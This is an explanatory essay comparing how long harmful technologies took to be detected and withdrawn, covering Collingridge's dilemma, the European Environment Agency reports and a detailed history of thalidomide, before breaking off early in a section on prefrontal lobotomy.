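# Technologies adopted and later reversed after harms became evident: thalidomide, lobotomy, leaded gasoline, DDT and asbestos

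## What counts as adopting a technology and reversing it

Societies took thalidomide, prefrontal lobotomy, leaded gasoline, DDT and asbestos into ordinary use and later gave them up, entirely or in part, because they did serious harm. Thalidomide was a sedative that damaged children in the womb when their mothers took it early in pregnancy. In a prefrontal lobotomy, a surgeon cut connections in the front of the brain to treat mental illness. Refiners added a lead compound to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. Farmers and health officers sprayed DDT to kill insects, and builders used asbestos because the mineral's fibres do not burn.

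These five cases can be read as evidence that societies correct their mistakes or that they do so far too late, depending largely on which dates are chosen. The time from the first complaint to the end of use in the last country can be many times longer than the time from the decisive study to the first ban. Comparing the cases therefore requires applying the same definitions to all five.

### The dates and the intervals between them

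*Adoption* is the start of general sale or routine use. Invention and the first trials come earlier, sometimes by decades, and reach few people. The *first warning* is the earliest recorded claim, even one with little evidence, that the technology causes the harm that later led to its withdrawal. Complaints about other harms do not count. *Detection* is when evidence published or presented to the authorities links the harm to the technology well enough to persuade independent experts. *Reversal* is the withdrawal, ban or abandonment of the main use, and it is partial if some uses continue.

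A warning can come long before anyone detects the harm. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference on leaded gasoline that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen only gradually. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), a chapter by Herbert Needleman and David Gee for the European Environment Agency, recounts the episode. Henderson's warning was a forecast, and independent scientists did not produce measurements to support it until the 1960s and 1970s.

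Part of such a gap may be *latency*, the time between a person's exposure and the visible harm. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a volume of case histories from the European Environment Agency, contrasts cholera, which appears within hours of exposure, with asbestos disease, which takes decades. Another part may come from the lack of a *comparison group*, meaning people, places or periods without the exposure, against which researchers can measure the harm. Needleman, for instance, collected milk teeth from thousands of children and compared those who lived amid heavy traffic with those in leafy suburbs. The urban children had up to five times as much lead, and the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests, as Mike Sutton recounts in a history of leaded petrol for *Chemistry World*. Needleman could make this comparison because exposure varied from place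 to place. When everyone is equally exposed, researchers can compare only with the past.

After detection the obstacle is more often *lock-in*, which is dependence on a technology, through equipment, skills, profits or habits, that makes withdrawal costly.

These dates define three intervals. The *detection lag* runs from adoption to detection, the *reversal lag* from detection to the first withdrawal or binding ban in a major market, and the *tail* from that withdrawal or ban to the end of the use worldwide.

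Authorities sometimes act before detection, which would make the reversal lag negative. In September 1854 John Snow, a London physician, advised the local authorities to disable a water pump in Broad Street, because nearly everyone who had died of cholera nearby in the first days of the outbreak had drunk from it. They removed the handle the next day. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected Snow's theory that dirty water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. The European Environment Agency cites the episode as a model of acting before proof, since a mistake would have done little more than annoy the pump's users. A mistaken decision about a profitable product in worldwide use would usually have more serious consequences.

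### One product, several answers

In this invented example, a chemist patents a floor varnish in 1932, and shops everywhere begin to sell it in 1940. In 1946 a factory doctor reports kidney disease in three of the workers who mix it. In 1958 researchers publish a comparison of floor layers who used the varnish with those who used wax, and independent experts accept that the varnish caused the disease. A team abroad repeats the finding in 1961. A large country bans the varnish in 1963, and the last country that still allows it bans it in 1990.

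| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, 1961 | First major ban, 1963 | 2 |
| Detection, 1958 | First major ban, 1963 | 5 |
| First warning, 1946 | First major ban, 1963 | 17 |
| Adoption, 1940 | Detection, 1958 | 18 |
| First major ban, 1963 | End of use worldwide, 1990 | 27 |
| First warning, 1946 | End of use worldwide, 1990 | 44 |
| Patent, 1932 | End of use worldwide, 1990 | 58 |

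The detection lag is 18 years, the reversal lag 5 and the tail 27. The manufacturer can also correctly say that the authorities acted within two years of confirmation, and a campaigner that the world took 44 years to act on a doctor's warning.

The date of detection is the least certain of these dates because it depends on a judgement about when the evidence became persuasive. A historian who thinks experts should have waited for the second study will date detection to 1961, which gives a detection lag of 21 years and a reversal lag of 2 years, but the total is still 23 years. Where historians dispute the date of detection, the total is therefore more reliable than either lag, and each lag needs a range.

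Latency also affects how to interpret the detection lag. Suppose that the kidney disease takes ten years to show in floor layers, though less in the factory workers, who breathe far more of the fumes. No study of floor layers could then have found it before 1950, so slow or absent research accounts for only eight of the 18 years in the lag. Because of the same delay, people who used the varnish in 1963 are still falling ill in 1973, after the ban. A count of years also leaves out the number of people at risk, and 18 years of small sales may do less damage than five years of use in every home.

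The varnish in this story never changes, so its adoption and reversal are easier to date than those of many real products. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the successor to the 2001 volume, notes that by the time clear evidence of harm exists, the technology has often changed, so its defenders can again claim it is safe. It is then unclear whether to date adoption from the original product or from the new version.

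### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Negligence can produce long lags. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, gave a reason to expect them even when people are careful. He had recently supervised a thesis (McEvoy, 1979) that included a case study of the removal of lead from American gasoline.

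In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) reports the argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change it to prevent them. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in the fuel. By the time everyone could see these effects, seventy years later, change had become very hard.

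In the meantime, other technologies come to depend on the car, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), connect it with the economist Brian Arthur's work on lock-in.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma had tried to improve prediction, which Collingridge thought hopeless. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and he held that people decide about a new technology in ignorance, meaning that they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He proposed making decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if a mistake in it is discovered quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and can be fixed at little expense. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing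 systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

Genus and Stirling list the warning signs Collingridge looked for, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure. Where the cost of undoing a decision is unknown, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it fails. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, and he distrusted fields dominated by a few experts. Genus and Stirling call this last concern the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

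The varnish could have been sold in one region for some years while builders elsewhere kept using wax. This would have made the decision easier to correct, because the other regions would have supplied a comparison group and the wax factories would still have been open when the harm was discovered. But the disease took ten years to appear, so a three-year trial would have shown nothing. Small steps and low fixed costs make a mistake easier to undo, but they don't make a slow disease appear sooner, which seriously limits this remedy for harms like that of asbestos.

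Croy objects that if prediction is impossible, nobody can tell early on how much to spend on flexibility, which Collingridge conceded is usually expensive. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes that turn up may also be trivial, and a less flexible course can be the reasonable one when a problem is urgent. Croy wants developers to include some correctable options among those they pursue, rather than make every technology correctable. He adds that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

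Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds the dilemma real but less severe than its starkest form implies. A new technology can do harm in familiar ways, and engineers and regulators understand smoke, waste and known poisons, whatever machine produces them. Parson's hard cases include technologies that do harm through a previously unknown mechanism, such as the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in living things, which Rachel Carson brought to public notice in 1962. They also include technologies whose effects depend mostly on how people choose to use them, and those too loosely defined to regulate.

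DDT, a fat-soluble chemical, fits that account well, but leaded gasoline does not. People had known since Roman times that lead harms the nervous system, yet it was added to the world's fuel for most of a century. Parson partly allows for this, saying that a product's defenders often win the early disputes even when the risk is well understood. Still, the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns ignorance, cannot explain every long delay, because people sometimes had the warning and did not act on it.

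### The European Environment Agency's two reports

Both volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* examine delays of that kind. The European Environment Agency commissioned 14 case studies for the 2001 volume and asked the contributors when the first credible scientific early warning appeared; when regulators and others acted or failed to act, and what they did; what the costs and benefits were, and how they were distributed; and what lessons might help future decisions. The asbestos history therefore runs from a British factory inspector's 1898 report to the British government's 1998 decision to ban white asbestos.

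This method measures from the warning, whereas the detection lag runs from adoption until experts are convinced. Under the agency's questions, the varnish would have a 17-year delay from warning to ban. The result is useful, but it combines the time researchers needed to establish the harm with the time governments then took to respond. It also depends on which early warning counts as "credible", which is easier to judge once the answer is known. The editors recognised this risk and wanted conclusions to reflect the spirit of the times rather than hindsight.

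The 2013 volume added leaded gasoline and DDT. This time, the European Environment Agency gave authors seven questions to structure their work and had experts review the case studies. Neither volume has a chapter on thalidomide or lobotomy.

The agency wrote in support of precaution, which may have influenced its verdicts. The 2001 volume describes the precautionary principle as a rule for acting to reduce threats that may be serious or irreversible before there is strong proof, while weighing the likely costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Many of the contributors had also taken part in the events they described, as the editors acknowledged. Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Needleman, co-author of the chapter on leaded gasoline, had collected the milk teeth. These contributors know the documents very well,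 so they are good sources for dates, but their involvement makes them less neutral about who was to blame.

In every case in the 2001 volume, authorities had wrongly judged something harmless. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, false alarms, but found none they considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four as genuine cases of needless regulation: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. This count does not support the European Environment Agency's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Regulation was not shown to be justified in all of the other 84 cases, which include alarms that never led to regulation and cases where the evidence is still undecided. The list was also drawn from accusations of false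 alarm rather than a full record of precautionary bans, so it cannot be used to estimate how often precaution is mistaken in general.

### Why these five cases

The five technologies are a medicine, an operation, a fuel additive, a pesticide and a building material, so no single industry or regulator can explain anything they have in common. Thalidomide's harm was visible at birth, months after the mother took the drug, while asbestos disease takes decades to appear. Lobotomy visibly changed patients soon after surgery, but it was difficult to get doctors to regard the change as damage.

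The cases also differ in who was exposed and in what it took to stop. Doctors could ask mothers whether they had taken thalidomide, but people who lived near roads could not avoid leaded exhaust. Surgeons could stop performing lobotomies, but farmers who gave up DDT needed another way to control insects, and a country that bans asbestos still has it in walls and roofs. Because all five technologies were reversed in some way, they are a biased sample of harmful technologies.

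## Thalidomide: a sedative withdrawn after about four years

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in November 1957, under the brand name Contergan, and withdrew it on 26 November 1961. By then companies were selling it in 46 countries. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015). The December 2025 review *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts the number at 12,000, with a death rate of 40 percent. The best-known sign was phocomelia, in which the long bones of an arm or leg are short or missing, so a hand may join almost directly to the shoulder. Many of the children also had damaged hearts, kidneys, eyes or ears.

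Some writers date the drug's arrival to 1956 because Grünenthal began selling Grippex, a flu remedy containing thalidomide, on a small scale that November. Thalidomide went on general sale under its own brand a year later.

### Why the drug looked safe

Barbiturates, the usual sedatives of the 1950s, could kill anyone who took too many. In 1956 three Grünenthal researchers, Kunz, Keller and Mückter, published tests on mice in which thalidomide seemed to lack this danger. A dose of 300 milligrams of phenobarbitone per kilogram of body weight killed half the mice, as did 600 milligrams of glutethimide, another sedative. Even 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide killed none. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also tolerated smaller daily doses of thalidomide for 30 days.

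Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, identifies the flaw in these tests. Thalidomide hardly dissolves in water, and the researchers never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. A mouse that absorbs almost none of a dose will survive it, however poisonous the drug is. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the whisky company that held the licence for Britain and the Commonwealth, wrote in 1960 that poor absorption might explain his own reassuring results. Some months after his first experiments, he tested finely ground thalidomide in a sugar solution, much like a syrup that Grünenthal had just begun selling for children, and found it highly toxic to mice.

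The evidence from patients was no better. A clinical report by Jung, printed directly after the mouse study, described 300 people who took 25 to 200 milligrams three times a day. Jung had no placebo group, did not say how long the treatment lasted and gave no figures to support the claim that blood and liver tests were normal. Widukind Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician who later traced the malformations to the drug, wrote about thirty years later that no journal should have printed either paper.

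Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before giving it to people. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and Vargesson treats the matter as still in dispute. Botting rejects this defence, citing meprobamate, a tranquilliser that Berger described in 1954. Berger fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined the pups, so at least one developer had looked for effects on offspring before Grünenthal published anything.

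It is less clear that such a test would have exposed thalidomide. Botting, who is arguing against antivivisection campaigners, has no doubt that the tests introduced in the 1960s would have done so. Those tests included rabbits, and in April 1962 Somers reported that thalidomide shortened the front legs of newborn rabbits. But Berger had used rats. In rats, the drug kills embryos more often than it deforms them, and the mother's body reabsorbs the dead ones. A rat study in 1956 might have produced small litters of healthy-looking pups, and a company could easily have overlooked the reduced litter size.

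### Nerve damage and the maker's replies

Grünenthal advertised Contergan as completely harmless, and sales rose steeply through 1959. From April that year, pharmacists and doctors reported to the company's representatives that patients had dizziness, tingling and abnormally cold hands and feet. In October a neurologist, Voss, wrote to the company about three patients who had developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves, after a year on the drug. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

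Voss presented his cases at a congress in Düsseldorf on 30 April 1960, and other doctors then reported theirs. When a second neurologist, Frenkel, submitted a paper on 20 patients, Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but for reasons that remain unclear the paper did not appear until 6 May 1961. The first report in a medical journal was a letter about four patients from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, published in the *British Medical Journal* on 31 December 1960. The patients' symptoms eased but did not go away when they stopped taking the drug. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal had to take steps to restrict the drug to prescription.

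The nerve damage gave no warning that Contergan also caused malformations. But if Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug in May 1961 because of the nerve damage, women who became pregnant that summer could not have bought it, and most of the affected children born in 1962 would have escaped harm.

### Tracing the malformations

The first affected child was born in December 1956. The father, a Grünenthal employee, had brought home sample tablets for his wife. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist, Weidenbach, described a child with phocomelia of the arms and legs. He found no similar case in the German literature, or in records going back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. He did not establish until 1965 that the mother had taken Grippex.

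In September 1960 Kosenow and Pfeiffer presented the cases of two children with severe skeletal malformations at a meeting of German paediatricians. The children had been born on consecutive days in the same small town, and two such rare births so close together suggested a common outside cause. More cases had appeared by 1961. Wiedemann had seen four children with these limb defects at his clinic in Krefeld between 1950 and 1959, and then saw 13 in ten months. He ruled out infection, radiation, contraceptive chemicals and attempted abortion, and concluded that a newly introduced poison was the cause.

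Lenz estimated in August 1961 that gross defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in Hamburg, and probably a hundred times or more in some towns of the Rhineland and Westphalia. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17 percent of all newborns in Hamburg, or about one in 600, had the new type of malformation, while other malformations had not become more frequent. More careful recording by doctors was therefore an unlikely explanation for the increase, because it would have raised the figures for other malformations too.

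William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, suspected the drug earlier and from far fewer cases. On 4 May 1961 he delivered a baby with a blocked bowel and phocomelia of both arms. His hospital had 4,000 births a year, and in seven years as an obstetrician he had never seen phocomelia there. A second baby with similar limbs was born 20 days later and a third on 8 June. McBride went through the mothers' case notes and found only one drug in them, Distaval, Distillers' name for thalidomide. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital's superintendent to stop using it.

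That first warning had no effect outside the hospital for five months. McBride tried to test the drug on mice and guinea pigs but had too few animals and no expertise. He twice asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney to take over, but the professor found the evidence circumstantial and would not spend money on an animal study. McBride also told Distillers' Australian representatives, who assured him they would inform London. The London office received the report on 21 November.

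In August, a West German paediatrician named Weicker correctly suspected Contergan, the West German brand of thalidomide, which was mentioned in five of the 20 case histories he had collected. He dropped the idea because the United States had no phocomelia and someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used thalidomide widely. His reasoning was sound, since a drug that millions took without any such births would be an unlikely cause. Had he known that Americans did not use it widely, the same comparison would have pointed to the drug. East Germany, which did not sell thalidomide, provided another comparison. McCredie notes in *The thalidomide story* that the epidemic stopped at the Iron Curtain.

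Asking the mothers did not settle the matter either, because many had forgotten taking the drug. It was widely described as harmless, so they had little reason to remember it. One parent gave Lenz a list of ten drugs that did not include Contergan. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about a fifth of the mothers who answered his first questionnaires reported taking thalidomide in pregnancy, and half did once he asked about it by name. Scientific American's podcast *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes the case of Linde Schulte-Hillen, whose husband Karl was helping Lenz with his interviews. She did not at first remember taking any, but later recalled swallowing a tablet or two on the day of her father's funeral, when she was a month pregnant.

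On 11 November 1961 a mother mentioned Contergan to Lenz. The next day a father told him that he blamed the drug, because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. Vandenbroucke (2003), for the James Lind Library, gives a slightly different account, in which a mother's tingling hands and feet, a sign of nerve damage, led Lenz to the drug. Lenz told Weicker, who went back to his much larger collection of case histories and found 34 in which the mother had definitely taken thalidomide. Lenz's own count reached 41 of 46 mothers of children with phocomelia, or about nine in ten. Contergan was popular, with 40 percent of the German sedative market by McCredie's figure, but the share of all pregnant women taking it must have been far lower than that.

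### From Lenz's letter to the withdrawal

Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and spoke to Heinrich Mückter, co-author of the 1956 mouse study. Mückter was now the company's chief scientist and received a share of the revenue from every package of thalidomide. The next day Lenz put his reasons in a registered express letter. He demanded that Grünenthal stop selling the drug until someone had conclusively shown it was safe.

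He then warned a paediatricians' conference, without naming the drug, that each month of delay would harm dozens more babies. McCredie dates this speech to 18 November and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* to 20 November. The earlier date fits better, because Scientific American places the conference on the weekend after Thursday the 16th, and on Monday the 20th Lenz was meeting three Grünenthal representatives. They demanded all his material and, the next morning, warned him of legal consequences if his accusations proved false.

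The two sides met again on 24 November at the regional health ministry in Düsseldorf. Lenz conceded he could not prove his case but said there could be no reasonable doubt. Grünenthal agreed only to print a warning against use in pregnancy. After its representatives left, the officials decided that a warning was not enough and that the state's interior ministry would cable local health departments to stop sales. On 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* ran the story. Within hours Grünenthal announced that it was withdrawing Contergan. It later explained to the medical association that press reports had "undermined the basis of scientific discussion".

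Distillers withdrew the drug in Britain on 2 December, according to Vandenbroucke, or in November, according to Vargesson. McBride's letter appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December, after both withdrawals. He reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5 percent for abnormalities of any kind. Botting calls this the first published record of the link, but according to McCredie, Lenz published in a German medical journal on 22 November.

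Vandenbroucke writes that, after warnings from both doctors, the company still took years to give in. That is true of the nerve damage, which Voss had reported two years earlier. But Grünenthal withdrew the drug 11 days after Lenz's telephone call about the malformations, and Distillers withdrew it less than six months after McBride first suspected it. Vandenbroucke's point about the press is better supported. During those 11 days Grünenthal offered a warning label, and it withdrew the drug on the day the public found out.

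### Warkany's doubts

Some experts still doubted that thalidomide caused malformations. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, then probably the most distinguished authority on their causes, pointed out that some women who had taken thalidomide while pregnant had healthy children, and that some mothers of children with phocomelia said they had never taken it.

The timing of exposure resolved the first objection. Thalidomide damages the embryo mainly between about 34 and 50 days after the mother's last period, when the limbs and many organs are forming, so a woman who began taking it later could have a healthy child. The second objection weakened when it emerged that several preparations contained thalidomide without naming it, so a mother could have taken it unknowingly.

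Warkany considered the end of the epidemic the real proof that thalidomide was the cause. Pregnancy lasts about 280 days from the last menstrual period, so the last women to buy the drug during the dangerous weeks of pregnancy, at the end of November 1961, would have given birth in the second half of July 1962. Births of affected children did stop about eight months after the withdrawal. Any other cause, such as a virus, would have had to disappear at the same time. Until then, researchers had compared mothers with one another and relied on the mothers' memories. The withdrawal allowed them to compare births in different periods without relying on memory.

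### Frances Kelsey and the American tablets

The American licensee, William S. Merrell of Cincinnati, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 12 September 1960 to sell thalidomide as Kevadon. The law then required evidence of safety but not of benefit. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the drug would be approved automatically. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, reviewed the application for the agency and found deficiencies in every part of it and in several later versions.

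The FDA did not learn of the nerve damage until February 1961. Kelsey reasoned that a drug able to injure an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus. While working on malaria drugs during the Second World War, she had seen that quinine passes from a pregnant rabbit to its fetuses, which cannot break it down. She asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe throughout pregnancy. Merrell had only poor evidence, all of it from late pregnancy. Ray Nulsen, a Cincinnati obstetrician, had published a favourable trial in June 1961. He later admitted in a deposition that Merrell's director of clinical research had written the paper, using results that Nulsen had passed on by telephone, or perhaps at lunch or over golf.

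Kelsey did not know about the malformed children in Europe. She kept the drug off the market because she had asked an ordinary question and received a poor answer, and she was still waiting for a better one when news of the German withdrawal reached the FDA on 30 November 1961. Another official might have approved the drug. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who went to Europe in early 1962 to investigate the epidemic, was convinced that the American system would have approved thalidomide.

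The system also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for "clinical trials" without the FDA's permission. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide* reports that the distribution of thalidomide involved more than 2.5 million tablets, over 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported having children with malformations. These numbers are minimums because the records were so poor. Merrell did not require doctors to track the tablets or report side effects, as Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a history of the drug in America, told Texas Public Radio for *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* in September 2026. As many people were exposed as in a very large trial, but almost nobody learned anything from it. Following up the 207 pregnancies could have revealed the harm.

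The FDA formally acknowledges 17 American cases. John Swann, its retired senior historian, told Texas Public Radio that the true number is certainly higher, since much of the drug was never accounted for. Vanderbes estimates there could be around a hundred survivors. If 40 percent of affected American babies died early, as elsewhere, a hundred survivors would imply at least 165 affected births, and more once later deaths are counted. Even several hundred cases would be far fewer than in West Germany, which had thousands in a population less than a third as large. Kelsey's delay prevented a disaster, but President Kennedy overstated its effect when he praised her for sparing the country the tragedy altogether.

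Many survivors grew up without knowing what had caused their birth defects. Nulsen delivered Gwen Riechmann, who was born in Cincinnati in May 1962 with shortened arms. Her mother had taken a single tablet, and Riechmann first heard the word thalidomide at about age 13. In 2018 she helped found USA Thalidomide Survivors, which supports the *Thalidomide Survivors Compensation Act of 2025*, a bill before the U.S. Congress. Representative Jefferson Van Drew introduced the bill on 28 October 2025, and the House referred it to nine committees. It would pay $150,000 to each person whom an expert panel accepted as a victim, and possibly more later. Applicants would need documentation of their exposure from a health professional. This could be hard to get because, according to Vanderbes, the women who took the drug had no prescriptions or labelled bottles to keep.

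In September 2026 the campaigners were still looking for co-sponsors. Laura Kendall, their director of government affairs, told WVXU that they needed at least 150 by the end of the year or would have to start again in the next Congress (*An Ohio company distributed a deformity-causing drug*). The bill gives the number of thalidomide samples as about 5 million, twice the older figure for tablets.

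### New drug laws and side-effect reporting

Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill before Congress that, by his own account, was losing momentum. In July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide, and the outrage over Merrell's tablets revived the bill. The resulting Kefauver-Harris Amendments took effect on 7 February 1963. Companies had to give the FDA a detailed plan of each clinical study and report findings during the study. Investigators had to sign contracts to record what drugs they received and who took them. Companies could no longer treat a lack of response from the FDA as approval.

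The amendments also required proof that a drug worked. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Critics blamed it for raising prices and blocking new medicines. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Those averages do not measure how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

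Britain had no system for approving drugs in May 1963, when Kenneth Robinson told the House of Commons that any manufacturer could sell any product without satisfying an independent body that it was safe. The Committee on the Safety of Drugs began work that June. It expected companies to follow industry guidelines that called for tests on pregnant rabbits and on pregnant mice or rats. Researchers had to examine the young and also count reabsorbed embryos, because reabsorption is thalidomide's most common effect in rats.

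Regulators also wanted to hear of harm sooner once a drug was on sale. Under Britain's Yellow Card system, doctors report suspected side effects to the authorities. McBride had depended on the seller to pass on his suspicion, which took months. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* traces the systematic reporting of side effects to the thalidomide disaster. Such reporting still depends on a doctor noticing something odd. Vandenbroucke thinks doctors detected thalidomide's effect because the malformation was striking and almost unknown. They would have had much more trouble with a drug that made a common illness somewhat more common, or with one like diethylstilbestrol, another drug taken in pregnancy, whose harm took two decades to show.

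### Return as a controlled medicine

In 1965 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, reported giving thalidomide as a sedative to a patient with erythema nodosum leprosum, an inflammatory complication of leprosy. The symptoms and skin lesions cleared within three days, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* (Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues, 2011). Researchers later found that the drug also acts on the immune system and blocks the growth of new blood vessels. The second effect led to interest in thalidomide as a cancer treatment, and Vargesson holds the same effect largely responsible for the malformations. McCredie, a radiologist, attributes them instead to damaged nerves in the embryo.

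The FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication in July 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006. Grünenthal had once sold the drug without prescription, but the 1998 approval came with a control programme, STEPS, that made it one of the most tightly controlled drugs in American pharmacies. Doctors and patients had to register. Women had to show a negative pregnancy test before treatment, use two forms of contraception and take a further test every month.

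In Brazil, which has the second-highest number of leprosy cases of any country, controls were weaker and thalidomide continued to harm children. Companies sold the drug there from 1958 until 1962, and in 1965 the government approved it for leprosy patients. Detailed rules on its use came only decades later. A monitoring network of Latin American hospitals recorded 34 affected children in South America between the 1960s and the 1990s, 33 of them in Brazil, according to *Teratogens*, an overview of birth-defect risks in Brazil. Most of the mothers were receiving treatment for leprosy. Three more cases followed between 2005 and 2010, including one in which a pregnant woman had taken tablets prescribed to her mother for myeloma.

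The true number is hard to establish. Vianna and colleagues counted newborns with limb defects like those thalidomide causes, and found 1.92 per 10,000 births between 1982 and 1999 but 3.10 per 10,000 between 2000 and 2008, when the drug was more widely available. But genetic conditions can produce similar defects, and the increase was no longer evident when the researchers left out specialist hospitals, which receive difficult pregnancies from elsewhere. They also investigated in detail all 16 newborns who fitted the pattern in one year. Two looked like thalidomide cases. Both mothers denied taking the drug, but many women in Lenz's inquiry had forgotten taking a tablet, so these denials are weak evidence.

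In 2003 Brazil passed a law requiring strict supervision of thalidomide, and in 2011 it added rules requiring pregnancy tests, effective contraception and a national register of patients. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (Machado de Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) reports that the health ministry still had no such register, although it had bought nearly 104 million tablets between 1998 and 2018. Some clinics were dispensing the drug without the required accreditation.

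### The three intervals

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | West German launch, November 1957 | Lenz's letter, 16 November 1961 | 4 years |
| Reversal lag | Lenz's letter, 16 November 1961 | West German withdrawal, 26 November 1961 | 10 days |
| Tail, as an ordinary sedative | West German withdrawal, 26 November 1961 | Last withdrawals elsewhere, 1962 or 1963 | Up to about 2 years |

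The delay between exposure and visible harm explains only about eight months of the detection lag. Modest sales before 1959 explain some of the rest, because they kept affected births few and scattered.

The ten-day reversal lag assumes that Lenz had made his case by 16 November, but the officials in Düsseldorf were not persuaded until eight days later. Anyone who shared Warkany's doubts would date detection to the summer of 1962, when the affected births stopped, which would make the lag about minus eight months.

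The date of the last withdrawals is uncertain. Vargesson writes that most of the world had withdrawn the drug by 1962, while Machado de Jesus and colleagues write that Grünenthal's withdrawals continued into 1963. The reversal is also only partial. Wimmelbücker and Kar (2023) report in *A history of thalidomide in India* that Grünenthal supplied the drug free for leprosy in India after 1965, and that the Indian authorities issued the first marketing licence for it in 2002.

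## Prefrontal lobotomy: an operation that fell out of use

A prefrontal lobotomy cut the nerve fibres (white matter) connecting the front of the brain to deeper regions, chiefly the thalamus. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation in 1935 and called it leucotomy, a name British doctors kept. It had no manufacturer, so no company could withdraw it as Grünenthal had withdrawn Contergan. The Soviet Union banned it, but in the United States, Britain and Norway it ended only as doctors gradually stopped performing it.

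### Moniz's first patients

Torkildsen, in *Lessons to be learnt from the history of lobotomy*, traces the idea of lobotomy to a 1935 congress in London, where the Yale physiologist John Fulton described two chimpanzees that no longer minded their mistakes after losing their frontal lobes. Ashley Robin, a psychiatrist at Runwell Hospital in Essex, gives these animals a much smaller part in *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*. Robin found less than half a page on the chimpanzee work in Moniz's 1936 monograph. Moniz had already discussed an operation with the surgeon Almeida Lima in 1933. Moniz believed that mental patients had dominating ideas because the connections between their brain cells had become fixed, and that destroying those connections would cure them.

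Lima first injected alcohol into the white matter. He then used a leucotome, an instrument that cut six cores in each side of the brain, according to *The Legacy of Egas Moniz*. Between mid-November 1935 and the end of January 1936, he operated on 20 patients. Moniz reported seven cured, seven improved and six unchanged. He had followed the earliest patients for up to three months and the latest for one month. In a second series of 18 patients, all with schizophrenia, he counted three as almost cured and two as much better, less than half the earlier success rate. Moniz and Lima still described the operation as simple and safe.

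Some patients became apathetic after the operation. In 1937 Moniz suggested that these patients, who had come to him from other doctors' wards, might have been apathetic already, since they "were not very well known before". That same year he declared that the treatment rested on its results and not on a theory. This was prudent, because nobody knew what the frontal lobes did, and Landis found none of the theories tenable when he reviewed them in 1949. But it meant that the case for the operation depended entirely on how doctors judged the results.

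### Crowded hospitals and a quick operation

The American Psychiatric Association estimated in 1948 that the country's mental hospitals were more than 50 percent overcrowded, and its inspectors found 29 hospitals with no psychiatrist. Elliot Valenstein gives these figures in *Great and Desperate Cures* (1986), a history of lobotomy that Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026) discusses. Doctors were already using insulin to put patients into comas, and drugs or electricity to give them convulsions. An effective treatment for syphilis of the brain, infecting patients with malaria, had won a Nobel Prize in 1927. Cutting the brain therefore seemed less outlandish than it does now.

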